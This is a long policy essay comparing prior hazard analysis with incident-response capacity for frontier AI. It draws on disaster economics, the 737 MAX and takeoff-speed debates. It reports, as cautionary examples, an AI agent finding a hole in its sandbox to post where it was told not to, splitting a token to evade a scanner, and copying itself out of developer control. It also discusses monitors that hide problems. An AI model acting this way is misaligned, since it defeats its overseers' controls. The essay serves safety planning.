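Natural disasters happen often enough for economists to estimate the return on preparing for them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) used US county records of federal spending, disaster damage and presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared changes within each county over time, so that permanent differences such as exposure to hurricanes would not distort the result, and controlled for nationwide changes in each year. They estimate that the average dollar of preparedness spending prevents more than $7 of damage within one election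 cycle and about $15 in all.

Any estimate of this kind has to account for the possibility that a county received preparedness money because it had just had an unusually bad year, in which case damage would probably have fallen the next year even without the spending. The $15 is also an average, and the next dollar may save less if governments have already paid for the best projects.

The larger problem for choosing between prior analysis and response capacity is that the study counts both as preparedness. The category includes flood protection, which reduces damage however people respond, as well as firefighter training and contingency plans for earthquakes and hurricanes. If half the money had gone to flood protection that saved $25 per dollar and half to training that saved $5, the average would be $15, and it would be the same if the two figures were swapped. The study therefore supports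 spending before a disaster but doesn't show how to divide the money.

The alternative in the study is disaster relief, most of which is direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. These payments cover damage but don't limit it, so they aren't response capacity. The result is therefore not evidence for prevention over response, because the option that did better includes trained fire crews.

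### What a drill can show

The same study can't isolate the value of drills. To measure it directly, researchers would need to compare how trained and untrained teams performed in similar real emergencies, and rarer emergencies allow fewer comparisons. Teams that volunteer for drills may also be better to begin with.

A drill can still measure whether a response would be fast enough. Six years before pilots faced an MCAS failure with passengers on board, a 2012 Boeing simulator session indicated that even a professional test pilot might not react to one in time. Boeing mentioned the result in at least six internal documents but kept assuming that pilots would cope. Drills are worth much less if a bad result has no consequences, so a developer could reasonably decide in advance what it will delay or switch off if its staff fail one.

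Pilots moving to the 737 MAX from the previous model needed no simulator session, only a computer course that the FAA thought would take about two hours. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, which suggests that it no longer thought the course was enough. But Boeing was also changing the software by then, so nobody can separate the effect of the training from that of the software, and the case does not prove that training would have saved the two aircraft that crashed.

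### Why people neglect one side

Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward the president's party for relief spending but, on average, do not respond to preparedness spending. They suggest several explanations from earlier research. Relief gives money to individuals, while preparedness mostly pays for things everybody shares. Journalists prefer to cover dramatic relief efforts. Voters may care more about the present than the future, and the benefits of preparedness may come after the president who paid for it has left office. Even then, nobody sees the damage a flood would have done without the new protection.

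Much of this probably applies to frontier AI, where a vigorous clean-up attracts more attention than a test or an early stop that prevented the harm. This lack of attention affects both prior analysis and response capacity, so the finding can't explain why a company would favour one over the other.

More disasters may not end the neglect of preparedness. A 2021 study in *Political Behavior*, summarised in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), suggests that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information or have misconceptions, not because they lack experience of disasters. If the same is true of AI, a clear public account of what failed and what fixing it would cost could do more for preparation than another incident.

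AI companies may have the opposite imbalance. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that their safety policies concentrate on prevention, such as capability tests and conditions for release, and neglect how companies, cloud providers and governments would act together if prevention failed. He attributes this to incentives. Everyone benefits from a shared response, but the burden falls on whoever has to slow development, narrow a release or pay for staff on standby. Companies also prefer to keep their intentions vague, because publishing a trigger for action limits what managers can do later.

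This explanation is incomplete, since the benefits of preventing a catastrophe are also spread over everybody. Mengesha himself thinks societies probably spend too little on AI safety in general. The difference may be that a company can run its own tests without anyone's help and needs the results to justify a release, whereas a plan for joint action is worth little until others join. He also cites experiments with a game about avoiding a climate disaster, in which cooperation collapses when players don't know how much effort is enough, even among those who want it to succeed. AI companies are in a similar position, because nobody knows at what point a failure becomes catastrophic.

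### A registry of response plans

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of emergency scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for these scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and overlaps, and suggest improvements. It could publish the scenarios but restrict access to the plans, because they might help an attacker.

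One of his scenarios is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. In an invented example, the developer might plan to ask a cloud provider to cut off the computers running the copy, while the provider might plan to act only on a court order. Each plan looks sensible alone, but anyone who read both would see that the copy could keep running for days.

The authority could discourage empty promises by giving companies with good plans lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when one of their triggers was met. The bond would create the obligation to act that was missing at the FAA in December 2018. But it would give companies a reason to choose triggers that are almost never met, so the authority would have to judge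 the triggers as well as the plans.

The smallest useful version needs only some scenarios, organisations willing to file plans, a body to review them and regular tabletop exercises. The exercises matter because a company can file a detailed plan without having the staff or the intention to carry it out. The voluntary US practices of October 2026 fill part of the gap but do not create a common set of plans.

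Mengesha still gives prevention priority for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. But he argues that additional effort would achieve most in preparing to respond when prevention fails. Even prevention that works 99% of the time will sometimes fail, and few people are working on the response. That is a good reason to expect that a little effort could improve coordination, though he doesn't estimate how valuable the improvements would be, and the work may be neglected because it is hard to do well.

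### Riskier releases and false confidence

A common objection to response capacity is that it makes people take more risks. The insurance models from the second section allow for this, and the 737 MAX suggests how it can happen in practice. MCAS relied on a single sensor. When American Airlines pilots challenged this after the first crash, a Boeing official answered that the trained pilot was part of the system, so there was a backup. Those pilots had not known that MCAS existed. Boeing was counting on pilots to respond, but it had a financial reason not to train them, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million for each aircraft if pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the previous model.

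A developer may be right to release a product sooner if a rollback really can undo the harm, but it is a problem when designers rely on a response that nobody has shown to work. When a safety case includes a response measure, a regulator could credit it only with the speed and success rate that ordinary staff had achieved in an unannounced drill. The NRC largely avoided the problem by ordering FLEX in addition to the plants' existing safety systems, so operators could not use portable pumps to justify going without permanent ones.

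Prior analysis can make people careless too. In December 2018 Boeing reviewed its original safety work on MCAS for the FAA. Engineers had finished the failure analysis before a late change to the software and had not repeated it, so Boeing's complete set of documents described the aircraft as it was before the change. They had treated repeated false activations as no worse than one. They had never used a simulator to test the loss of one sensor followed by bad data from the other, because they thought it extremely improbable. Boeing concluded that none of this had broken a rule, and the FAA reached the same conclusion in its own review.

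A response plan can also create false confidence, since Mengesha warns that organisations might treat filing one as enough preparation. This risk is therefore no reason to prefer hazard analysis or response capacity over the other, but it is a reason to give both analyses and plans expiry dates, like the lapsing approval in the STPA example. A shutdown plan, for instance, should lapse when the developer moves its models to a new data centre.

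### Which findings carry over to AI

The dollar figures apply least to frontier AI. Healy and Malhotra could estimate a return because floods and storms strike some of the 3,141 US counties every year. Frontier AI has only a few serious incidents on record and no catastrophe, so $15 per dollar can't be used as an estimate of the return on AI safety. About half of that return arrives after the first election cycle. A flood wall may last for decades, but a test or response plan written for one model may be out of date within a year.

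The lessons about organisations depend less on how often accidents happen. A worrying estimate can fail to reach the person in charge at an AI company as easily as it did at the FAA. OpenAI's staff saw the alert of 27 June and let the evaluation continue, a similar failure on a smaller scale. But the 737 MAX is famous because the aircraft crashed again. Nobody investigates the occasions when a regulator let an aircraft fly and nothing happened, so the case is no guide to how many unnecessary groundings a stricter trigger would cause.

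The principle behind FLEX also seems useful for AI. Reactor operators have to cool the fuel whatever goes wrong, and responders to an AI incident will probably always have to cut off the agent's network access, credentials and computing power, so both can prepare without knowing the cause. Unlike a flood, however, a capable agent might seek out the shutdown mechanism and disable it. Reactors also change little from year to year, which helps to explain why FLEX costs an average site $24 million to set up but only about $150,000 a year afterwards. An AI developer constantly changes its models and computing clusters, so it should expect to spend a much larger share of its money on keeping the response up to date.

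## How does the expected speed of AI progress shift the balance?

The faster a developer's models improve, the more often it has to redo its hazard analyses and response plans. Faster progress also leaves people fewer mild failures to learn from before one they can't survive, and a more capable system may do more damage before anybody stops it. These effects don't all favour the same kind of work, so anyone who expects fast progress still has to decide which matters most.

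### What counts as fast

A takeoff that one writer calls slow may be very fast by ordinary standards. AI Impacts, a research group, compares two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today.

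Speed also differs from continuity. Progress is continuous if each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last, but it can still be very fast if new models arrive every week.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff but still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Anyone who assigns similar odds has to plan for both.

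### Learning from mild failures

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI models begin to cause noticeable but survivable failures at one level of ability and could cause a catastrophe after their ability has doubled six more times. If ability doubles every four months, developers have two years between those points. If they need three months to notice a failure, explain it and fix the cause, they could learn from eight failures, one after another. If ability doubles every month, they could learn from two, and if it doubles every week, a catastrophe becomes possible before they have fixed the cause of the first failure.

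Developers can also get more lessons by learning faster. In the two-year case, cutting the three months to six weeks would allow 16 lessons instead of eight. Good logs and quick investigations would therefore be valuable even if they never stopped an incident early. If ability doubled every week, the same improvement would allow just one lesson.

OpenAI bases much of its safety strategy on the hope that it will have many chances to learn. *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for a gradual transition with a tight feedback loop. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in one sudden step. On that view, developers can only practise for that moment and treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant, which is why OpenAI at first held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually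 more useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one in use, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post biases the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). His worry is reasonable, because a developer that learns from failures in use also exposes people to those failures. Iterative deployment is worthwhile only while the failures stay mild, and somebody has to judge beforehand whether they will. OpenAI partly accepts this, and says it may restrict some future models to trusted users or constrained settings.

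The best evidence for learning from use comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI gave limited internal access to a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a post on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox so it could post there. In another case, a scanner stopped it from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when it needed them.

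OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity.

But OpenAI had not applied this lesson across the whole company. On 20 July 2026, the day it published this account, it traced the Hugging Face break-in to agents in evaluations it hadn't been monitoring. It couldn't fully undo even the harmless GitHub post. Staff closed it quickly, but other participants had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it.

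Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks this way of learning must eventually end. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal." Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, explains that the two think people could solve the technical problem by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight did, if they could keep trying after each failure. People may not get that chance with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

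The main disagreement is over whether mild failures will teach people how to prevent the fatal one. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but not 10% of the human impact on the environment. Christiano had anticipated this example, writing that evolution was not selecting apes for usefulness, whereas AI developers do aim for it, so AI's usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky thought this gave a reason to doubt the comparison with apes but no reason to expect smooth progress in AI.

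His example about concealment matters more here. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions would expect its operators to catch it, so it would behave well, but one that was certain it could hide everything might misbehave. Its ability to hide its actions would have grown gradually, but its operators would have seen good behaviour until the disaster.

The agents of 2026, by contrast, broke rules while writing openly about it, and their operators had several warnings. So there is at least some period in which AI systems fail visibly and people survive. Yudkowsky never denied that. He expected that people would always be able to point to some earlier system as a sign of what was coming. We can't infer from the 2026 warnings whether a later, more careful model would give any. *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes a reviewer's claim that continuous progress, even if relatively fast, gives people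 more than one chance. The claim is true only if the early failures are similar enough to the fatal one for people to learn how to prevent it.

### Harm that grows during the response delay

Some harms grow in proportion to what is already there, such as the number of computers an agent controls when it uses each one to attack others. If H₀ is the harm at the start, T the response delay and d the time in which the harm doubles, then

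harm = H₀ × 2^(T/d)

Over a delay of 24 hours, the harm doubles if d is 24 hours and grows 64-fold if d is 4 hours.

| Doubling time d | Growth over 24 hours | Growth over 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 4 hours | 64-fold | 8-fold |
| 1 hour | About 17 million-fold | About 4,100-fold |

Shortening the response delay by one doubling time halves the harm, which reduces expected harm as much as halving the chance of the failure. To match a hazard analysis that halves that chance, responders have to act 24 hours sooner if the harm doubles every 24 hours, but only 4 hours sooner if it doubles every 4 hours. Up to a point, faster-growing harm therefore makes investment in response more attractive.

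Hiring more engineers would hardly help once people can't respond any faster. Even under OpenAI's new rule, a pause can come an hour after a monitor flags something. If the harm doubles every ten minutes, it grows 64-fold in that hour. The developer would need to prevent the failure or have software that stops the system without waiting for a person.

Growth also stops when nothing is left to damage. If an agent starts with control of one computer on a network of 1,000 and doubles that number every four hours, it will control all of them after about 40 hours. A team that responded on the third day would save none of them.

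Harm in real incidents often grows more slowly than the formula assumes. At Hugging Face, the activity of OpenAI's agents soon dropped sharply. If the harm there had instead doubled every day until OpenAI began stopping them, it would have grown about 360-fold. The storage agent's harm grew by one customer a minute, so halving the delay would have halved the harm. A developer can check its own records to see how harm grew in its past incidents.

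The doubling time d describes how fast one failure spreads, not how fast AI improves. A computer worm could double every few minutes during a takeoff that lasts decades, and a very fast takeoff could include a failure that harms one customer at a time. The two speeds are probably related, because more capable agents can work faster and run more copies of themselves in parallel. But even without a view on takeoff, a developer can see that its switch is too slow for a failure it has already had.

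### Analyses that go out of date

METR measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, current systems can complete tasks about 2.8 times (2^(6/4)) as long as the systems described in a six-month-old analysis could. If an analysis takes three months to write and stays in use for another six, the factor reaches nearly five by the end.

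Danger does not necessarily rise at the same rate as the length of tasks models can complete. An analysis of how a model handles medical questions may still be sound after a year, while an analysis of a sandbox may be useless after a month if the next model can find a way out. For example, tests for models that worked for short periods were of little use for OpenAI's long-running model, which would spend an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox. Measurements of task length can also become unreliable as models improve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

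If a developer wants its hazard analyses never to lag AI ability by more than one doubling, it has to redo them every four months at the current rate. If ability doubled every two months, the same protection would take about twice as much work.

Broad precautions stay useful longer than precautions against specific dangers. An agent with no route to the internet can't reach a stranger's server, and this stays true for a while as the agent improves, even if nobody updates the list of things it might try there. In incident response, an alarm for a known pattern of behaviour goes out of date about as quickly as a test for the same pattern, while the ability to cut off credentials and computing power lasts longer. Fast progress is therefore a reason to move effort from specific dangers to general controls, both before and after release. That shift may matter more than how effort is divided between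 prior analysis and response capacity.

### When waiting for evidence is acceptable

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's rule for deciding which dangers to work on now. For most risks, it favours an "observe and mitigate" strategy, in which a developer releases the technology in stages, watches for harm, and then aims stricter measures at the problems that have occurred. Early restrictions can backfire, and the paper cites the airline industry, where removing economic regulation brought large benefits without making flying less safe.

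Shah and colleagues don't accept waiting to observe a harm before addressing it when the harm is severe, meaning consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. When scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, they had to rule it out by theory because they couldn't risk a test. But precautions against dangers that nobody has observed rest on little evidence and may prove unnecessary or useless. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

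They propose working now on dangers whose necessary abilities they can already foresee, and leaving the rest until later. This is safe as long as ability doesn't jump suddenly when computing power and research effort increase gradually, and safety research speeds up along with everything else. Neither condition requires progress to be slow in calendar time.

The condition about safety research is the weaker of the two. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capability research at roughly similar rates for now, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and preparing data. They say it is hard to predict whether this will last. If AI came to speed up capability research much more than safety research, the dangers they had put off studying could arrive before that research was done.

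Somebody also has to notice when the reason for postponing work on a danger no longer holds. One danger the paper puts off is goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it learns during use. The paper argued that AI systems were still weak at learning new things on the spot, citing the ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of puzzles that people find easy and AI systems found hard. Sixteen months after publication, ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 97.5% on the benchmark's first version. That score removes one of the stated reasons for waiting, though it doesn't show that models' goals drift, because a model can solve puzzles without its goals changing. Anyone who postpones work on a danger should state which result would reopen the decision and who will check for it.

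### Why a fast takeoff doesn't simply favour prior analysis

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, sets out the argument for doing safety work before release. Today a developer that learns of a jailbreak can fix it in the next version. In a fast takeoff, the developer might have to deal with every possible jailbreak before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely by the time a fix was ready.

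Developers have not managed a thorough hazard analysis even for models they know well. A fast takeoff would require a much more complete analysis, in less time, of systems nobody has experience with, and the analysis would go out of date sooner. Expecting a fast takeoff therefore makes both incident response and thorough prior analysis look hopeless.

This helps to explain why many people who expect a fast takeoff want a halt. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should not build it until they can work out how to prevent that. Transformer's *Book Review* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares want every cluster larger than eight of the best chips of 2024 to be monitored, and it considers the policies in their book draconian.

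A halt still depends on prior analysis, but the analyst only has to show that nobody has good grounds for calling the system safe, which is much easier than listing the ways it could fail. But a halt also deprives people of the system's benefits and, if progress would have been slow and the failures mild, of the chance to learn from those failures.

Others conclude that AI systems will have to do more of the incident response. Shah and colleagues think accelerating progress could leave people very little time to notice and respond to new problems, and they would have AI do more of the safety work. In their scheme, a monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable one that uses more. They also want safety measures that a developer can put in place at short notice, because they think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030.

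A monitor built from a similar model may have the same faults as the system it watches, or it may deliberately fail to report problems. Developers would have to test for both possibilities before relying on the monitor, so automated response also needs a good deal of prior analysis. Automated response is safest when the action is easy to reverse, as when OpenAI's monitor pauses a session that the user can resume after a false alarm.

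Expecting slow progress doesn't simply favour response capacity either. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well overall but isn't clearly safer in every way. Companies have commercial reasons to fix failures that annoy their customers, and a slow takeoff will give them plenty of time to do so. Much of that response work will happen even if the people doing it aren't especially worried about catastrophe. A researcher who is worried about it might therefore achieve more by looking for failures that customers never notice.

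### Time for everyone else to prepare

People other than developers also need time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems people build, and how they spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They urge governments and others to also reduce the harm an AI ability does at a given level of spread.

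In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time available for this an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee what malicious users will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when that ability is widely available. Each new best model costs more than the last, but the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She therefore shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about trying to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation.

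How long the buffer lasts depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The estimate of a few months in AI as Normal Technology also counts models offered through a company's service, where the company can still monitor and block users. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis's *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gave the leading closed model 58 points on its index of ability. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points for its new open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Open-weight models were therefore clearly behind, but a gap in points doesn't translate directly into months.

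Suppose water companies need 18 months to protect their control systems against a new kind of AI-assisted attack. If open-weight models become capable of assisting the attack two years after the first closed model does, the companies can wait until a developer has demonstrated the danger. If the lag is six months, they have to start a year before any model has the ability, when they have only a forecast to act on. A shorter lag therefore makes prior analysis more valuable to defenders.

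Toner would lengthen the buffer in two ways. Developers can delay the open release of new abilities, and researchers can forecast specific dangers earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps people make biological weapons. She would use the time for both prevention and response, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how an economy would recover from large cyberattacks.

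She doesn't claim this will always be enough. If several new dangers arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and a risk of losing control of AI systems, she would not be optimistic. She is also less hopeful about adaptation as a defence against AI systems that autonomously act against people, because nobody has dealt with anything like them.

AI as Normal Technology expects the economic effects of AI to come slowly, because companies have to build products, change how they work and deal with regulation before a new ability makes much difference. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for any of this. Slow economic change is therefore less reassuring. Organisations such as water companies and hospitals adopt new tools slowly, so attackers could have a new ability well before defenders have changed anything.

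### Calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Three days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

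OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had already asked whether the whole field should slow down to study its systems more carefully as they approach the ability to improve themselves. Earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. By his account, AI went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

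A slower pace would help both kinds of safety work. Analysts could finish studying a system before it changed, and responders could rehearse on the same systems they would have to stop. Both would have more time to learn from each failure before the next model arrived. Someone who can't decide between prior analysis and response capacity can therefore still support a slowdown.

Slower AI progress wouldn't slow an incident that had already begun, though. An agent that doubles its hold on a network every four hours will do so whether its successor is due in a month or a year. The extra time helps only if the developer uses it to make its response faster or the failure less likely, as OpenAI did in the summer when it attacked its own defences during a pause.

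Short pauses also give little extra time. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, and progress stops completely during a halt, an 11-day halt like OpenAI's in September leaves that length about 6% shorter than it would have been. Eleven days can be enough to close a hole in a network, but not to develop a new method of analysis. A less careful competitor may also catch up with a company that pauses alone, which is why Amodei asked for coordination.

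In September, Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves. They could improve incident response by shortening the time before someone outside the company learns of a problem, but the part of the proposal that would slow development still needed an agreement between competitors.

### Harms that never set off an alarm

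Some harms develop so slowly that the speed of AI progress hardly affects anyone's chance of noticing them. Shah and colleagues use the term "structural risks" for harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour or repairing one system could not have prevented. One example is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control over their affairs little by little without any AI system seizing it. Their plan excludes these risks because each tends to need its own approach, often with new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create.

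In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system decides the simplest cases. It does well, so each year the office gives it harder ones and hires fewer caseworkers. After ten years, nobody in the office has decided a difficult case without the system, and nobody can tell whether its decisions are still fair. No decision along the way was obviously wrong, so a response team would have no first harmful act from which to measure its delay. Rolling back to an earlier version of the system wouldn't restore the caseworkers' skills.

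An ordinary alarm can easily miss a change like this. Suppose the office counts wrongly refused claims and sounds an alarm if the number rises by more than 10% from one month to the next. A 2% monthly increase would never set it off, but after five years the number would have more than tripled. Comparing each month with the first year would reveal the rise within months, if somebody could still recognise a wrong refusal.

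Faster responders can't help here, because once somebody notices the problem there are usually months or years to act. The office needs to decide at the beginning what to measure and what to compare it with. It would also have to keep enough people in practice to check the system's work, which will look like a waste of money every year the system does well.

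## How does irreversible harm shift the balance?

Almost every serious failure does some permanent damage, like the caseworkers' lost skills. But responders may still be able to limit how far the damage spreads, so not all of the failure's harm belongs in the irreversible share.

In the worked example from the second section, prior analysis became the better use of effort once the irreversible share passed about 27%. A developer that treats every failure with a permanent effect as wholly irreversible will overestimate that share, favor prior analysis too readily, and put too little effort into incident response.

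### What responders can still limit

Grounding the 737 MAX fleet after the first crash would have saved all 157 people aboard the second aircraft, but nothing could bring back those who died in the first. When deaths come one after another, responders can prevent the later ones. When a single event causes them all, such as an explosion at a chemical plant, responders can prevent almost none. Compensation doesn't make these losses reversible. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or if the available remedy isn't enough.

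Developers can't recall published model weights either. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a company can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't withdraw them afterwards. The framework is from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes models itself and so has little reason to exaggerate this problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

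If a downloadable model turns out to have a fault, its developer can publish a corrected version, but other companies have to choose to install it. Careful companies will, while somebody who downloaded the model to misuse it has no reason to. A correction therefore helps prevent accidents but does almost nothing to prevent misuse. The developer also can't see who is misusing the model.

Others can still limit some of the misuse. The largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues think well-resourced actors pose most of the danger. Cloud companies could refuse to run versions retrained for attacks, and defenders could fix the weaknesses those versions exploit. But one skilled group can retrain a model and pass the result to thousands of others.

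Theft may leave responders slightly more room to act. A thief often has reasons to keep a stolen model private, which gives the developer some time to warn likely targets. With luck, the police might seize the thief's only copy.

How much harm a release adds also depends on what people can already download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is how much a release increases the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so on this measure OpenAI's release added little. This argument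 can support a release by a developer that follows others, but not by the first developer to publish a new ability. And if ten developers each add a little risk, the total may be large even though no single release looked dangerous.

A pathogen makes its own copies, so recovering the original sample after a release doesn't stop the spread. But if each infected person would infect 2.5 others on average, the outbreak will shrink once isolation, protective equipment or vaccines prevent more than 60% of those infections. Hospitals and health agencies do most of this work. The AI developer can block further requests and tell the authorities what its model helped somebody make, which might speed up the search for a treatment. If the model was open-weight, the developer has no logs to give the authorities.

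A lasting loss of human control over AI is wholly irreversible, so responders can act only before it becomes permanent. OpenAI lost control of its agents for days in July and regained it, but nobody can be sure of recognising the last moment when control can be regained. Yudkowsky's argument that people get only one try is about this kind of failure. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that openness makes it worse. Even so, a developer can't switch off an agent running on a stranger's computers, so publishing the weights removes at least one way of stopping it.

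People can also come to depend on a system so heavily that switching it off becomes too expensive, even though the switch works. Suppose a fault in a hospital network's AI system would do $500 million of harm, and a shutdown costs $1 million. Shutting down after an alarm is then worthwhile on average if the alarm has more than a 0.2% chance of being real. Ten years later, the hospitals have sold their old software and a shutdown costs $100 million, which raises that threshold to 20%. Responders can still isolate one faulty function or move the most urgent patients to a backup system, but only if somebody has kept a backup working.

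### The value of keeping an option open

Economists worked out why a person may do better to delay an irreversible choice. The main papers are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Claude Henry's work, including *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974).

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farmland. Clearing it now rules out preserving it later, while leaving it standing keeps both choices open until next year, when biologists may know whether it contains anything valuable. A cost-benefit study that compares only clearing now with preserving forever leaves out the value of finding out first. Quasi-option value is how much better it is, on average, to wait than to take the best choice available now.

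Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publication would bring a benefit of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of 100 if it isn't, and the developer thinks it is 92% likely to be safe. A year of testing would show whether the model is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit by 2.

| Choice | If safe (92%) | If unsafe (8%) | Expected value |
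|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 | −100 | 1.2 |
| Test for a year, then publish only if safe | 8 | 0 | 7.36 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | 8 | −100 | −0.64 |
| Host the model now, with a rollback that caps the loss at 15 | 10 | −15 | 8.0 |

Testing first is worth 6.16 more than publishing now, even though publishing now has a positive expected value and would pass a simple cost-benefit test. Testing avoids an expected loss of 8, while the delay reduces the developer's benefit by 1.84 on average. Testing first would still be better if the delay used up as much as 8.7 of the benefit of 10.

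Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something from it. If the year passes without any useful tests and the developer then publishes anyway, the delay turns a small expected gain into a small expected loss. The OECD makes the same point about ignorance that nobody can resolve. The tests don't have to be perfect, though. If they never flag a safe model as unsafe but detect only half of unsafe models, testing first is still worth 3.36. It beats immediate publication as long as the tests detect more than about 23% of unsafe models.

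The answer depends heavily on the 8% chance that the model is unsafe. If the chance is only 1%, publishing now is worth 8.9 and testing first 7.92. The two are equal at about 2%, and few developers could tell a 1% chance from 4% for a kind of harm that has never happened. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which Bulte and colleagues found that option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The same is probably true here, so a developer should make a serious estimate of the danger before arguing about the value of waiting.

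The developer in the example must also publish everything or nothing. When people can choose any amount in between, the case for holding back applies less generally. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect applies more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift benefits from one period to another.

### When hosting beats waiting

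In the last row of the table, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers use the model through a service. Releasing the model this way is better than testing it for a year first, because customers benefit immediately and the developer can limit the loss by rolling the model back. Good response capacity can therefore be a reason to release a model sooner.

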